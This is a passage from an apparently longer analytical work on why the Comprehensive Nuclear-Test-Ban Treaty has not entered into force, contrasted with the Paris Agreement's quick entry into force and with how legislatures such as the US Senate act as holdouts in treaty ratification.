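Negotiators wrote the entry-into-force clause with eight states in mind. Five were the nuclear-weapon states recognised by the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT): China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. The other three, India, Israel and Pakistan, had never joined the NPT. Nearly every other country had promised under that treaty not to acquire nuclear weapons, and so had no weapons to test.

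The most detailed history of the talks is *Unfinished Business*, which Rebecca Johnson wrote for UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. She had followed the negotiations in Geneva for a group of campaign organisations. China, Russia and the United Kingdom insisted most firmly that the treaty must bind India, Israel and Pakistan. Egypt and Pakistan backed them, Egypt to bind Israel and Pakistan to bind India. China did not want India to become a serious nuclear competitor. Russia probably wanted to make sure China joined, since China might have stayed out if India did. British officials expected a strict clause to reassure Pakistan, which would then sign and leave India isolated outside the treaty.

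In March 1996 Britain suggested a formula that covered only the eight states, but almost everyone disliked it. India and Israel objected that it singled them out. Japan and South Africa feared that it would make the three outsiders look like legitimate nuclear powers, and some of the five recognised powers did not want to share their status.

The chairman of the talks, the Dutch ambassador Jaap Ramaker, then tried a less direct list. His draft of 28 May required ratification by the 37 states that would host a main seismic station or a radiation laboratory in the treaty's monitoring network. He later called it a placeholder that he hoped would push delegations to find something better. Russia promptly declared the clause final, and China and Pakistan endorsed it.

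India called these tactics coercive and withdrew its monitoring stations from the network on 26 June. The final text therefore drew its list from nuclear reactors instead. According to a commentary on the annexes that FAS, the Federation of American Scientists, hosts online, a state had to meet three tests:

- It belonged to the Conference on Disarmament on 18 June 1996. The conference had admitted new members, including Israel, the day before.
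- It appeared in one of two International Atomic Energy Agency lists, one of states with power reactors and the other of states with research reactors.
- It took part formally in the conference's 1996 session. This test left out Yugoslavia, because governments disagreed about who should inherit its seat.

Forty-four states met all three criteria. The formula covered the eight target states without naming them as a group, but it also gave 36 other states a veto. Three of today's nine holdouts, Egypt, Iran and North Korea, are among those 36. All three states belonged to the NPT in 1996, and the negotiators treated North Korea as a country that had already given up the right to test. Carlson (2019), in *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*, counts 35 of the 44 as states that the NPT already prohibits from having nuclear weapons, so requiring their ratification adds little.

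### India's refusal

India had proposed in January 1996 that the treaty enter into force only after all its parties had committed to eliminating nuclear weapons within ten years. It argued that a test ban alone would preserve the advantage of the five recognised nuclear powers. On 20 June its ambassador, Arundhati Ghose, added that India would accept no wording that could "affect our sovereign right to decide" whether to join.

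The American analyst George Perkovich had warned negotiators earlier that month that making India's ratification indispensable would turn the treaty into an explosive issue in Indian politics. He argued that requiring India to join would be self-defeating if it was unlikely to do so. At a meeting on 26 June the British ambassador, Michael Weston, reportedly said that India was "wriggling on the end of a hook", and Ghose replied that India was no longer a colony.

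Some diplomats blamed Weston for the final breakdown with India, while others thought India had already decided to walk away. Indian politics supports the second view. Atal Bihari Vajpayee, who became prime minister that May, reportedly authorised nuclear tests at once but lost office after 12 days, before they could take place. A government under that kind of pressure might have rejected the treaty whatever its entry clause said, but the clause meant that India's refusal kept the treaty from entering into force for every other country.

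The Conference on Disarmament worked by consensus, so India could also stop it from adopting the text. IPPNW's *30 years later* (2026) recounts that negotiations ended on 9 August without agreement. Australia and Belgium took the treaty to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by 158 votes to 3. Pakistan voted in favour but refused to sign until its regional situation allowed, which diplomats took to mean until India signed. The British plan had therefore failed before the treaty opened for signature.

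### Whether a softer clause was possible

The negotiators discussed several rules that left room for missing ratifications. The table applies the main proposals to the states that have ratified today.

| Proposal | Rule | Result with today's ratifications |
|---|---|---|
| United States, first option | 95 per cent of the listed states must ratify | Blocked: 42 of the 44 would be needed, and 35 have ratified |
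| United States, second option | After two years ratifiers may waive missing names, but only if all five nuclear-weapon states have ratified | Blocked by China, Russia and the United States |
| United Kingdom, March 1996 | The eight target states must ratify | Blocked by six of the eight |
| Australia | Each ratifying state may waive the list for itself | In force among the states that chose to waive it |
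| Austria | Two years after the first ratification, ratifiers may decide to apply the treaty provisionally | Available since October 1998 |
| Ramaker, June 1996 | If listed states are still missing after five years, 75 ratifications are enough, unless a ratifier asks for a conference, which decides by two-thirds | Probably in force |

American negotiators worried more than their British and Russian colleagues about an overly strict entry-into-force clause, but under both American proposals the treaty could not have entered into force until the United States ratified it. Mexico described the condition that all five nuclear powers ratify first as "multi-hostage taking".

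Ramaker's formula came closest to solving the problem, but he presented it only eight days before his deadline for finishing the talks. It also still began with the list of monitoring hosts that India had rejected. China, Pakistan, Russia and the United Kingdom turned it down immediately, while India, Israel, Japan and the United States showed some interest. The United States also tried to use the entry clause to bargain with China and Russia over inspections, and publicly opposed the list of 37 only after that failed.

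With a softer clause, the treaty might have lost some of its most important signatures. China and Russia told Ramaker that they would not negotiate on any draft without a strict clause, and he feared that a rejection would send the talks back to the beginning. Some evidence suggests that they were bluffing. China's chief negotiator, Sha Zukang, later said that binding the three outsiders had been very important, but he never described it as a condition for China's agreement. A former American official recalled a memo from Moscow suggesting that the five nuclear powers conclude a treaty among themselves if the conference missed its September deadline. If the memo existed, Russia was prepared to join a treaty that did not depend on India. But the evidence for the memo is one person's memory, and UNIDIR found that few if any of the negotiators in Geneva knew about it.

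### What the nine missing states want

Most of the required states ratified quickly. The dates in the CTBT Article XIV Conference's *Draft Final Declaration and Measures to Promote the Entry into Force* (2025) show that 30 of the 44 had ratified by the end of 2000, including Russia. Six more followed, the last of them Indonesia in February 2012. The total fell from 36 to 35 when Russia withdrew its ratification on 3 November 2023.

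In *Embedding the CTBT in norms, law and practice*, Johnson described the position of each of the other eight holdouts in 2013, drawing on public statements and private conversations with officials. Some of these positions may have changed since.

| State | Signed | Reason or condition | Waiting for |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes | The Senate refused its consent in 1999 | No other state |
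| Russia | Yes | The United States has not ratified | United States |
| China | Yes | It would ratify once American ratification was certain | United States |
| India | No | It objected to a test ban without disarmament; officials would reconsider after others ratify | United States and China |
| Pakistan | No | It supports the treaty but will not join before India | India |
| Israel | Yes | It worries about intrusive inspections and Iran's nuclear programme | Probably Iran and Egypt |
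| Egypt | Yes | It supports the treaty but has tied other arms treaties to Israel's joining the NPT | Probably Israel |
| Iran | Yes | It publicly supports the treaty | Possibly Israel |
| North Korea | No | It wants to demonstrate its nuclear weapons | No other state |

The obstacle to American ratification is the Senate, which must approve a treaty by a two-thirds majority. On 13 October 1999, 48 senators voted for the test ban and 51 against, leaving it 19 votes short. Johnson mistakenly states that a majority voted in favour. According to *CTBT the unfinished agenda*, an article in the Pakistani newspaper The News, the main objections concerned whether the United States could detect cheating and keep its own weapons reliable without testing.

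The technical case against ratification has weakened since then. The US National Academy of Sciences concluded in 2012 that the country could maintain a safe and reliable arsenal without tests, and the monitoring network showed that it worked by detecting North Korea's explosions. Even so, President Barack Obama, who supported the treaty, put other business first, partly because his administration feared that a second defeat would do more damage than the first. In 2018 the Trump administration announced that it would not seek the Senate's approval.

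China sent the treaty to its National People's Congress around 2000 and has left it there. Chinese officials told Johnson in 2012 that they had seriously considered ratifying first to help the treaty's American supporters. They decided against it because American politicians might give nothing in return, leaving China with no leverage. They thought Russia had made that mistake by ratifying in 2000. Russia's leaders may have come to agree, since they revoked the ratification in 2023. They still blame the United States for keeping the treaty out of force, according to *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026), a report in the Russian newspaper Коммерсантъ.

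Indian officials repeated to Johnson that India would not stand in the way of the treaty, which commits India to very little. Some also said that the test ban could now help India by reinforcing Pakistan's promise not to test. But they saw no point in reopening the debate before the United States and China ratified. Several doubted that Pakistan would keep its word and follow India, because it might hold out for political or economic benefits.

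The nine holdouts therefore fall into three groups. In the first, Russia and China have reason to wait for the United States, India for China, and Pakistan for India. In the second, Israel, Egypt and probably Iran each have reason to wait for one of the others. The third is North Korea alone, whose decision depends on its own nuclear policy.

American ratification would help most, but it might not be enough. If each of the other four states in the chain had an 80 per cent chance of ratifying once the states ahead of it had done so, all four would ratify only about 41 per cent of the time. Even then, the treaty would still need the three Middle Eastern states and North Korea.

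Much of this waiting has no legal purpose. The treaty binds no state until all 44 have ratified, so China could ratify today without accepting the full ban before the United States does. India and Pakistan, which have not signed, would take on slightly more by going first, because signing would oblige them not to defeat the treaty's purpose. For a state that has already signed, the main disadvantage of ratifying first is political, because the state gives up something it might later exchange for another state's ratification.

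### Why nobody has bought the missing ratifications

Supporters of the test ban have to win over nine states, whereas in 2004 the European Union needed only Russia and had something that Russia's president wanted. The model of several indispensable states predicts that a deal becomes less likely as the number of holdouts grows.

Most of the nine also want things that an outside government could not provide. India wanted the nuclear powers to disarm. Israel wants assurance about Iran. China and Russia want American ratification, which only the US president and 67 senators can deliver. The European Union, one of the treaty's most consistent supporters, can offer none of these things. The United States could offer more to the other holdouts than anyone else, but it is a holdout itself, and several of the others are waiting for it to ratify.

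Some concessions that a holdout might seek would undermine the treaty. Johnson expected Pakistan to ask for the access to civilian nuclear trade that India had gained from its 2008 agreement with the United States, and considered that too much to give. Nuclear technology could make Pakistan's weapons programme harder to restrain, whereas a trade concession on gas did not make Russia's emissions harder to control.

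The 2008 agreement was also a missed opportunity. It gave India benefits that it valued highly, and the United States could have asked India to sign the test-ban treaty in return. President George W. Bush's administration did not press for this because it opposed the treaty and had no reason to use its leverage to get India to join.

The clearest concession to a reluctant state came before the treaty's text was final. In January 1996, when the monitoring network seemed settled, Russia demanded extra stations near the other nuclear powers' test sites. China objected strongly. After the United States mediated, the negotiators moved one planned station from California to Nevada, close to the American test site, and moved another in Kazakhstan closer to China's site at Lop Nor. The United States also offered Russia separate confidence-building measures. In return, Russia dropped its proposal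 to replace some ground-based radiation sensors with aircraft.

Russia could make this trade because the negotiators needed its agreement to finish and controlled what it was asking for. Neither is true of the nine states today. The test ban's supporters also have less reason to make concessions than Kyoto's did, because the test ban already delivers a good part of its benefits without being in force, whereas Kyoto would have bound nobody without Russia. Johnson reported that some non-nuclear governments doubted whether the last few ratifications deserved much attention.

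### What works without entry into force

The treaty requires its verification system to be ready when the treaty enters into force, so the signatories began building the system in 1996. They set up a Preparatory Commission in Vienna, with the legal standing of an international organisation, and fund it using the United Nations budget scale. Carlson puts the 2018 budget at $132 million. By September 2025, 307 of the monitoring network's 337 planned facilities had been certified. The facilities monitor for explosions underground, underwater and in the atmosphere, and sample the air for radioactive material.

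The network's first serious trial was North Korea's first nuclear explosion, in October 2006. Within two hours, member governments had an automatic preliminary analysis based on data from more than 20 stations. The network also detected North Korea's five later tests, the last in 2017.

Countries have also largely stopped testing. They carried out more than 2,000 nuclear explosions in the decades after 1945. The table shows when each nuclear-armed state last tested, leaving out Israel, which has never acknowledged a test.

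| State | Last acknowledged test |
|---|---|
| Russia (as the Soviet Union) | 1990 |
| United Kingdom | 1991 |
| United States | 1992 |
| China and France | 1996 |
| India and Pakistan | 1998 |
| North Korea | 2017 |

The treaty does not explain all of this, since the first three states in the table had stopped testing before negotiations began. Its influence is clearer in China and France, which tested during the talks and then stopped and signed. Weapons scientists in several countries suggested to Johnson that the treaty had also held back political pressure for more tests. India and Pakistan declared moratoria after their 1998 tests, although neither had signed. But a moratorium is only a policy, which a government can end without breaking any treaty.

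On-site inspections are the most important verification tool that is not yet available. Seismic data can show where an event happened and how large it was, but may not distinguish a very small nuclear explosion from a chemical one. Inspectors could look for physical evidence on the ground, but only the Executive Council can send them, and it will not exist until the treaty enters into force. The treaty's compulsory procedures for consulting a suspected state are also unavailable.

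The partial system may even make some holdouts more comfortable. The United States receives the network's data, belongs to the Preparatory Commission and has kept its freedom to test. Some critics call this arrangement unsustainable, but it has lasted for three decades.

### The dispute over renewed testing

The ratifying states met in New York on 26 September 2025 for one of the regular conferences held under Article XIV to speed up ratification. Their draft declaration regretted the lack of progress and urged the nuclear-weapon states to ratify "without delay and preconditions". It listed Egypt, Israel and Yemen as the only non-ratifying signatories taking part. It did not list the United States, China, Russia or Iran.

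About a month later President Donald Trump ordered the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. It was unclear what he meant. In the podcast episode *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, Lewis and Stein (2025) pointed out that the Department of Energy is responsible for testing the weapons themselves, and that some people thought Trump meant missiles. Statements by the vice president and the defence secretary did not settle the question. Russia also threatened to resume testing. According to the Associated Press, Trump accused Russia and China of conducting tests, and both deny it.

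In early 2026 the United States alleged that China had carried out a very small nuclear explosion at Lop Nor in June 2020. The available seismic data are inconclusive, according to *The CTBT at 30* (2026), a speech by the head of the Arms Control Association, an American group that supports the treaty. If the treaty had been in force, the United States could have requested an inspection soon after the event. As things stand, the United States cannot prove its accusation, which would also be hard for China to disprove.

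By October 2026 no state had openly resumed testing. According to experts interviewed in Losey's *Experts* (2025), American tests might help rivals more than the United States, because other countries would probably test too and could catch up on nuclear knowledge. That gives the United States a reason not to test even without the treaty. *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reported that funding problems were threatening the monitoring network.

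### Ways around Annex 2

Supporters have proposed four ways to bring the treaty's rules into effect without all 44 ratifications. Carlson, a former head of Australia's nuclear safeguards office, examined the legal problems with each.

Amending the list of 44 required states would be the most direct way to bypass holdouts, but the treaty's amendment clause takes effect only after the treaty enters into force. Governments got around a similar obstacle when they used a separate agreement to change the seabed-mining rules of the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea before that convention was in force.

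The ratifying states could instead adopt a protocol or resolution waiving Annex 2's requirement that all 44 states ratify. They might do so at an Article XIV conference, which can decide by consensus on lawful measures to "accelerate the ratification process". The objections are that the negotiators considered a waiver in 1996 and left it out, and that excusing a state from ratifying does not accelerate its ratification. Each ratifying state also agreed to be bound only after all 44 had joined, and the others cannot force it to accept different terms. Carlson therefore considers consensus essential, which means that removing the nine vetoes would require the consent of all 179 ratifying states.

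A new treaty could copy the old text and set a lower threshold for entry into force. It would bind only the states that joined it, and many of them would need parliamentary approval again. If some ratifiers of the original stayed out, the test ban would split into two systems with overlapping members. Governments would also have to decide the status of monitoring stations in countries that had signed only the first treaty.

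Under the fourth option, provisional application, states would apply the treaty as binding law before it enters into force. Many countries applied the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade this way for 47 years. Article 25 of the Vienna Convention allows provisional application if the treaty provides for it or if "the negotiating States" agree to it in some other way. The test-ban treaty does not provide for it. Carlson reads "the negotiating States" as every state that took part in adopting the treaty at the General Assembly. On that reading, a conference of ratifiers would not be enough, but a new Assembly resolution could be. Johnson thinks most of the ratifying states could agree on a protocol themselves and then ask the Assembly to endorse it.

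When Austria proposed provisional application in 1996, the United States objected that a provisionally applied treaty would lack the legal force to send inspectors into a suspected state without its cooperation. The objection still holds for any state that stays outside the arrangement. A narrower version would provisionally apply only Article I, which bans testing. Carlson thought this more realistic and wanted France, Russia and the United Kingdom to take part because they were the nuclear-armed states that had ratified the treaty. Russia has since withdrawn its ratification, leaving only France and the United Kingdom.

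None of the four options would bind the nine holdouts. An inspection at Lop Nor would still need China's consent. Supporters also disagree about how the holdouts would react. American negotiators argued in 1995 that states outside a functioning treaty would have a reason to join, because they would lose influence over the organisation that runs it. But once the treaty was in force without them, other governments would have less reason to press them to ratify or offer them anything in return.

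## How the Paris Agreement entered into force in under a year

The Paris Agreement entered into force 328 days after governments adopted it. The Kyoto Protocol took more than seven years, and the test-ban treaty is still not in force after thirty. The Paris Agreement needed at least 55 parties that together accounted for at least 55 per cent of global greenhouse gas emissions. That threshold was demanding, but no single state was indispensable, the agreement required little of governments that joined, and by September 2016 some governments were more worried about being left out than about joining too early.

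### The sequence of ratifications

Governments adopted the agreement in Paris on 12 December 2015, and few expected it to take effect soon. Yeo (2016) notes in *Paris Agreement on climate change to 'enter into force'* that until the penultimate draft, the text contained no option for entry into force before 2020.

On 31 March 2016, presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping promised that the United States and China would sign the Paris Agreement in April and join it "as early as possible this year", according to the White House's *Joint Statement by President Obama and President Xi Jinping of China* (2016). On 22 April, 174 countries and the European Union signed the agreement in New York. Fifteen parties, most of them small island states, also deposited their instruments that day. China and the United States deposited theirs together on 3 September and called on others to follow, expecting the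 agreement to enter into force that year, according to the White House's *U.S.-China Climate Change Cooperation Outcomes* (2016).

| Date in 2016 | New parties | Total parties | Share of emissions on the official list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 April | 15, mostly small island states | 15 | Under 0.1% |
| 10 September | Includes China and the United States | 27 | About 39% |
| 26 September | Includes 31 that joined at a UN event on 21 September | 61 | 47.79% |
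| 4 October | India and New Zealand | 63 | 52.11% |
| 5 October | European Union and seven of its members, Canada, Bolivia and Nepal | 74 | 58.82% |

The September totals come from the Congressional Research Service and from the Council of the EU's *Environment Council* (2016), and the final total comes from the World Resources Institute's *Paris Agreement Clears Final Hurdle*. The agreement took effect on 4 November, 30 days after the threshold was met. The next UN climate conference opened in Marrakesh on 7 November, and Americans elected a president the next day.

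### What China and the United States changed

China and the United States together could not have blocked the agreement, because the other states had 62.02 per cent of the emissions on the official list. But their refusal would have given the other states much more leverage. States with almost 89 per cent of the remaining emissions would have had to join, so the European Union acting as a bloc, Russia alone, or India and Japan together could have blocked the agreement.

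Once China and the United States had joined, the agreement needed only 17.02 of the remaining 62.02 percentage points of global emissions, or about 27 per cent. Even if the European Union and Russia had both refused, the other states would still have held 42.41 points. By joining early, the two largest emitters removed the leverage that other large emitters might have had.

The margin also depended on old data. Yeo cites estimates that China produced 27 per cent of global emissions in 2014 and the United States 15 per cent. On those figures, the rest of the world accounted for only 58 per cent, so if both countries had stayed out, any other state with more than 3 per cent could have blocked the agreement.

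The March promise changed what other governments expected. In late April, World Resources Institute's *Getting Over the Finish Line* counted 42 countries, with 49.3 per cent of emissions, that had joined or said they would join early. China and the United States accounted for more than three-quarters of that share. The paper showed that Russia could close the remaining emissions gap alone, as could any two of Brazil, India and Japan, or Japan with South Africa and South Korea, or various groups of smaller emitters. Because so many combinations would work, no government could ask for much in return for joining.

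In the ten-state example, outsiders do best, so when several states could fill one place, each hopes another will. Under the Paris Agreement, staying outside had a disadvantage, because only parties could vote at the first meeting, which was due to start deciding the agreement's detailed rules. Other countries could attend only as observers. A government could delay without risking its vote while entry into force was years away, but after 3 September a delay of a few weeks might leave it without one.

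### The European Union's accelerated procedure

The European Union is the clearest case of a party that joined sooner because others had. In mid-September, most commentators expected the Union to join in 2017, according to the Congressional Research Service. Its leaders had said in March that they wanted to be parties from the start, but the agreement was now expected to enter into force earlier. Bruegel's *Could Europe come up short in the race* called entry into force without the Union a "nightmare scenario", because the Union would have no vote and would look foolish after leading the campaign for the agreement. AFP's *EU agrees to ratify Paris climate deal* (2016) reported that ministers hurried because they feared the United States and China were leaving them behind.

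The legal obstacle was that the Union and all 28 members had to ratify, because the agreement covered some matters under the Union's authority and others under its members' authority. They would normally have deposited their instruments together, after the slowest parliament had voted. On 30 September, environment ministers agreed that the Union could go ahead with the members that were ready, which were Austria, France, Germany, Hungary, Malta, Portugal and Slovakia.

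The European Union's own instrument of ratification added nothing to the emissions total, because the official list counts only its member states. The seven members that joined on 5 October accounted for 4.57 per cent of emissions, compared with 12.08 per cent for all 28, and raised the total from 52.11 to 56.68 per cent. Without them, the other countries that joined that day would have raised it only to 54.25 per cent, below the 55 per cent threshold.

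The seven were therefore pivotal as a group that day, but they weren't indispensable. Either Japan, with 3.79 per cent, or South Korea, with 1.85 per cent, could have closed the remaining gap alone, and a White House official expected both to join before the end of the year. The European decision probably brought entry into force forward by weeks.

The accelerated procedure required unanimity among the members, which gave Poland, with 1.06 per cent of emissions, a veto it did not have under the agreement itself. Climate Home News reported that Poland was holding out for assurances that it could keep building coal plants. Agence Europe's *Unanimous agreement at Council for EU to ratify Paris Agreement next week* reports that ministers responded by repeating a 2014 promise that leaders could re-examine the Union's climate policy, and by saying that national emissions limits would take account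 of each country's energy mix.

Agence Europe called these assurances "marginal". Poland could delay the Union's joining the agreement but was unlikely to delay the agreement's entry into force for long, which limited its leverage.

### A text that one president could accept

Ratifying also placed little burden on states. Under Kyoto, governments negotiated each industrialised country's target and made it binding. Under Paris, each government chooses its own target and must submit a new one every five years. Daniel Bodansky, a law professor writing for the United Nations audiovisual library, explains that parties have no legal obligation to achieve these targets. A state that expects no burden has nothing for others to compensate. The drawback was weaker restraint, since the first round of targets fell well short of the agreement's temperature goals.

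American politics was one reason for the design. The Senate had opposed a Kyoto-style agreement since 1997, and Republicans controlled it in 2015. The Obama administration wanted a text that the president could accept without a Senate vote. Werksman (2020), who was a lead negotiator for the European Union, writes in *Remarks on the International Legal Character of the Paris Agreement* that several compromises, made partly to suit the United States, weakened the agreement's legal force.

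That plan almost failed on the last afternoon. The final draft of Article 4.4 used "shall" for developed countries, which were to take the lead with economy-wide emissions targets, and "should" for developing countries, which were to do more. Friedman (2015), in *How the world solved the 'shall' crisis*, reported from the hall that Secretary of State John Kerry told the French hosts the United States would not support the agreement unless "shall" became "should". *The last minute correction to Paris* (2015) explains that "should" made the sentence a nonbinding goal, to which the president could commit the country alone. It adds that the French reportedly warned that reopening the text could wreck the deal, because India and others wanted changes too.

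After negotiators huddled twice on the conference floor, an official read out the change from "shall" to "should" in a list of typographical corrections. Todd Stern, the chief American negotiator, called "shall" a clerical error, and Werksman confirms that an earlier draft had said "should". Gurdial Singh Nijar of Malaysia, who spoke for a group that included India, was not persuaded. He told Friedman that "shall" had been a red line for his side and that the United States always got what it wanted.

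Kerry used his leverage before adoption, when the other governments badly wanted American support and could still change the text. It did not depend on the entry threshold, since the agreement could have entered into force without the United States. The threat was believable because everyone knew how the Senate would vote. Like Russia's demand for more monitoring stations in the test-ban talks, it worked at a stage when the others only had to change a draft to make a concession.

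Obama signed the instrument of acceptance on 29 August 2016. According to the Congressional Research Service, members of Congress had introduced four resolutions in 2015 to express the view that the agreement needed the Senate's consent, but Congress took no further action on them.

### The American election and the withdrawal clause

Donald Trump had promised to take the United States out of the agreement if he won the election on 8 November. Under Article 28, a party can give notice of withdrawal only once the agreement has been in force for it for three years, and the notice takes effect a year later. Entry into force on 4 November 2016 therefore kept the United States in until 4 November 2020. RMI's *Paris Climate Agreement* described this as critical for holding the next administration to the agreement.

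Entry into force also protected the other parties from an American reversal. Before that date, a new president could have withdrawn the American acceptance at once, much as Russia later revoked its ratification of the test ban treaty. Without the American share of emissions, the total on 5 October would have been 40.93 per cent. Supporters would have needed another 14.07 points to reach 55 per cent, more than the combined shares of Russia, Japan and South Korea.

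Walt (2016), in *How Donald Trump Helped the Paris Climate Deal Become Law*, concluded that governments rushed to ratify because they feared a Trump victory. This is plausible, and The Christian Science Monitor's *EU Paris ratification* also reported European leaders suggesting that ratification was too important to leave until after the US election. But Obama and Xi made their promise in March, before Trump won the Republican nomination, and Bruegel attributed Europe's hurry that September entirely to the first meeting under the agreement and the Union's reputation. The Marrakesh conference opened one day before the election, so the ratification dates cannot show which deadline mattered more.

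If the threshold had been 65 per cent, China and the United States could have blocked the Paris Agreement together, and the 58.82 per cent reached on 5 October would have fallen short. Supporters would have needed Russia, or several other emitters, to join in time.

The worry about missing the first meeting turned out to be exaggerated. By October 2016 the French and Moroccan hosts were proposing to suspend the meeting so that countries that had not yet joined could help write the rules. Governments extended the session and adopted most of the rules only in December 2018. A country that joined in 2017 therefore lost little, though no government could be sure of that in September 2016.

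### Russia and Turkey as late joiners

Russia had been able to delay Kyoto until it received a trade concession on gas prices. In April 2016, World Resources Institute thought Russia was again the only country that could close the gap to the threshold alone. Yeo reports that Russia said it would not speed up ratification just to catch up with others, and the threshold was met without it. Russia joined in October 2019, with no known comparable concession.

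Russia was a large emitter and unenthusiastic about both Kyoto and Paris, but under Paris other states could replace it. This suggests that its leverage in 2004 came from Kyoto's threshold and the American withdrawal. The comparison is imperfect because Russia's relations with Europe had deteriorated since 2014, and a similar trade deal would have been hard to reach anyway.

Turkey's case suggests that a country can have leverage even when its ratification is not pivotal. Turkey had 1.24 per cent of emissions and signed in April 2016, but did not ratify for more than five years. It objected that the 1992 climate convention classed it with the industrialised countries, which shut it out of the main fund for developing ones. Turkey ratified in October 2021, when the agreement had already been in force for almost five years, and agreed that month to about $3.2 billion in loans from the World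 Bank, France and Germany for its climate plans.

Other governments could still value Turkey's participation for its own sake, but this differs from leverage over a threshold, as the ten-state example shows. Once seven states have ratified, an eighth would raise the payoff of each of the other nine by 1, so together they would pay up to 9 for it to join. They would pay up to 27 for the seventh to join, because without it there would be no treaty. The eighth state's refusal is credible because it does better outside the treaty and would need at least 5 to join.

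The $3.2 billion overstates what Turkey gained by waiting. Turkey has to repay loans, and it did not get the new classification it wanted. The European Union had also proposed a charge on carbon-intensive imports in July 2021, which gave Turkey, a major exporter to Europe, a separate reason to ratify.

### The American withdrawals

A US president could join the Paris Agreement acting alone, and a later president could withdraw the same way. Trump announced the first withdrawal on 1 June 2017, but Article 28 delayed it until 4 November 2020, the day after the next presidential election. President Joe Biden deposited a new acceptance on 20 January 2021. The United States became a party again on 19 February, according to Harvard's Environmental & Energy Law Program, after 107 days outside the agreement.

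The withdrawal clause had kept the United States in the agreement for a whole presidential term the first time, but the second exit took only a year. The three-year restriction, counted from the American return, had expired in February 2024, so only the one-year notice period still applied. The United Nations' *United States of America* (2025), the official notice, dates the withdrawal to 27 January 2025 and its effect to 27 January 2026.

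The agreement did not collapse after either US withdrawal. The United Nations climate secretariat lists 194 of the climate convention's 198 parties as parties to the agreement. The other four are the United States, Iran, Libya and Yemen, according to The Independent's *US officially withdraws from Paris Agreement setting 'disturbing precedent'*. The remaining parties account for about 81 per cent of emissions on the official list, which is still above the threshold, and the threshold applied only to entry into force.

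Werksman argues that agreements approved by more than one branch of government survive political change better. That may be true in general, but the alternative in 2016 was probably no American membership, as under Kyoto. The climate convention is also evidence against relying on the Senate's consent for protection. The United States ratified it with that consent in 1992, and the Trump administration gave notice of withdrawal anyway. The United Nations' *United States of America* (2026) dates this notice to 27 February 2026, so the United States remains a party to the convention until 27 February 2027.

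Leaving the convention makes a return to Paris harder. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* notes that a state that withdraws from the convention also counts as leaving its protocols, and that only parties to the convention can join the Paris Agreement. A future president would therefore have to rejoin the convention first, and lawyers disagree about whether the Senate's 1992 consent would still be enough. Resources' *America's Great Global Governance Withdrawal Risks Global Climate Action* warns that this exit may be lasting.

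The United States was officially absent from the November 2026 UN climate conference in Antalya, Turkey. American lawmakers and governors who attended promised that the country would return to the agreement "with humility" (Volcovici, 2026, *Absent officially, unofficially 'America is all in' at COP31*). They could not ratify anything themselves, and the next presidential election is in 2028.

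## Legislatures as holdouts

Many leaders must win a vote in their legislature before they can ratify a treaty, so legislators can hold out for better terms or refuse any terms at all. By contrast, Putin could get the Kyoto Protocol ratified when he chose because his party controlled the Duma, and Obama joined the Paris Agreement without asking the Senate. Needing a vote can help a leader negotiate abroad, because foreign governments may offer more if they believe legislators would reject a less favorable deal. It can also leave the leader with a signed treaty that they can't ratify.

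### How a constraint at home can help abroad

Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, argued that negotiators can gain by giving up their freedom to concede. If the US government is free to accept any deal, its partners may wait for it to give way, but waiting is pointless if a law limits what it can accept and Congress clearly won't meet in time to change that law. Schelling warned that the law may require more than the partners can concede, in which case the talks fail.

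In *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, Putnam (1988) developed this into the theory of two-level games, in which leaders bargain with one another and with groups at home. He called the set of agreements that would win approval at home a country's "win-set". A larger win-set makes a deal more likely, but it also lets the other side push for terms closer to what it wants.

Suppose a deal can fall anywhere from 0 to 10, and higher numbers are better for the home country. The foreign government will accept nothing above 8. The home president will accept 2 or more.

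| Least the home legislature will approve | Deals everyone accepts | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| No approval needed | 2 to 8 | 5 |
| 6 | 6 to 8 | 7 |
| 9 | None | No deal |

Suppose the two governments would both accept anything from 2 to 8 and settle in the middle, at 5. A legislature that needs at least 6 improves the deal to 7, the middle of the remaining range. A legislature that needs at least 9 prevents any deal.

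A president therefore wants the legislature to look demanding but not impossible to satisfy. Putnam describes how President Jimmy Carter managed this before the 1978 economic summit in Bonn, where West Germany wanted the United States to import less oil. Carter sent Senator Robert Byrd to Bonn and then discussed his political problems at length with Chancellor Helmut Schmidt. Schmidt came away convinced that Carter could not lift controls on oil prices immediately but could do so by 1981. Carter promised to lift them by the end of 1980. He put off the full price increase until after that year's presidential election, and American oil prices reached world levels by October 1981.

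Doubt about whether the legislature will approve a treaty can also weaken a negotiator, because the other side values the negotiator's promises less and may ask for more in return. Putnam calls it "involuntary defection" when a negotiator can't deliver because legislators reject the deal, to distinguish it from deliberate cheating. The US Senate's requirement of a two-thirds vote increases this risk.

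### The Byrd–Hagel resolution

In June 1997 Byrd, a Democrat from the coal state of West Virginia, and Chuck Hagel, a Republican from Nebraska, introduced a resolution on the coming climate talks in Kyoto. It had 65 sponsors, according to an article reprinted in the Congressional Record (1997). On 25 July the Senate passed it by 95 votes to 0. It opposed signing any agreement that would do either of the following:

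- set new emission limits for industrialised countries without also scheduling limits for developing countries in the same period;
- cause "serious harm to the economy of the United States".

The resolution did not bind the president. But a treaty needs 67 votes if all 100 senators are present, so at least 62 of those 95 would have had to accept a protocol that broke these conditions.

The Senate's demand about developing countries, equivalent to 9 on the scale from 0 to 10, was probably impossible to meet. In Berlin in 1995, governments, including that of the United States, had agreed that the new protocol would not limit those countries' emissions.

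For *Why the United States did not become a party to the Kyoto Protocol*, Hovi, Sprinz and Bang (2010) interviewed 26 German, Norwegian and American participants and observers. Many Europeans had not taken the Senate's resolution at face value. One German said that most delegations overestimated the president's power and thought Clinton could push the treaty through the Senate. Another pointed out that parliaments pass resolutions all the time and governments ignore them. Others suspected the American delegation of using the Senate as an excuse to put pressure on Europe.

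The suspicion was reasonable, since Byrd himself later described the resolution as an effort to strengthen the American negotiators' position. But as one Norwegian observed, senators could have been sincere about the resolution even if they also intended it as a bargaining chip.

The United States won concessions at Kyoto. It obtained emissions trading and the Clean Development Mechanism, which gives industrialised countries credit for projects that cut emissions in developing ones. These rules lowered the cost of meeting a target, which partly addressed the Senate's economic condition, but developing countries accepted no limits on their emissions.

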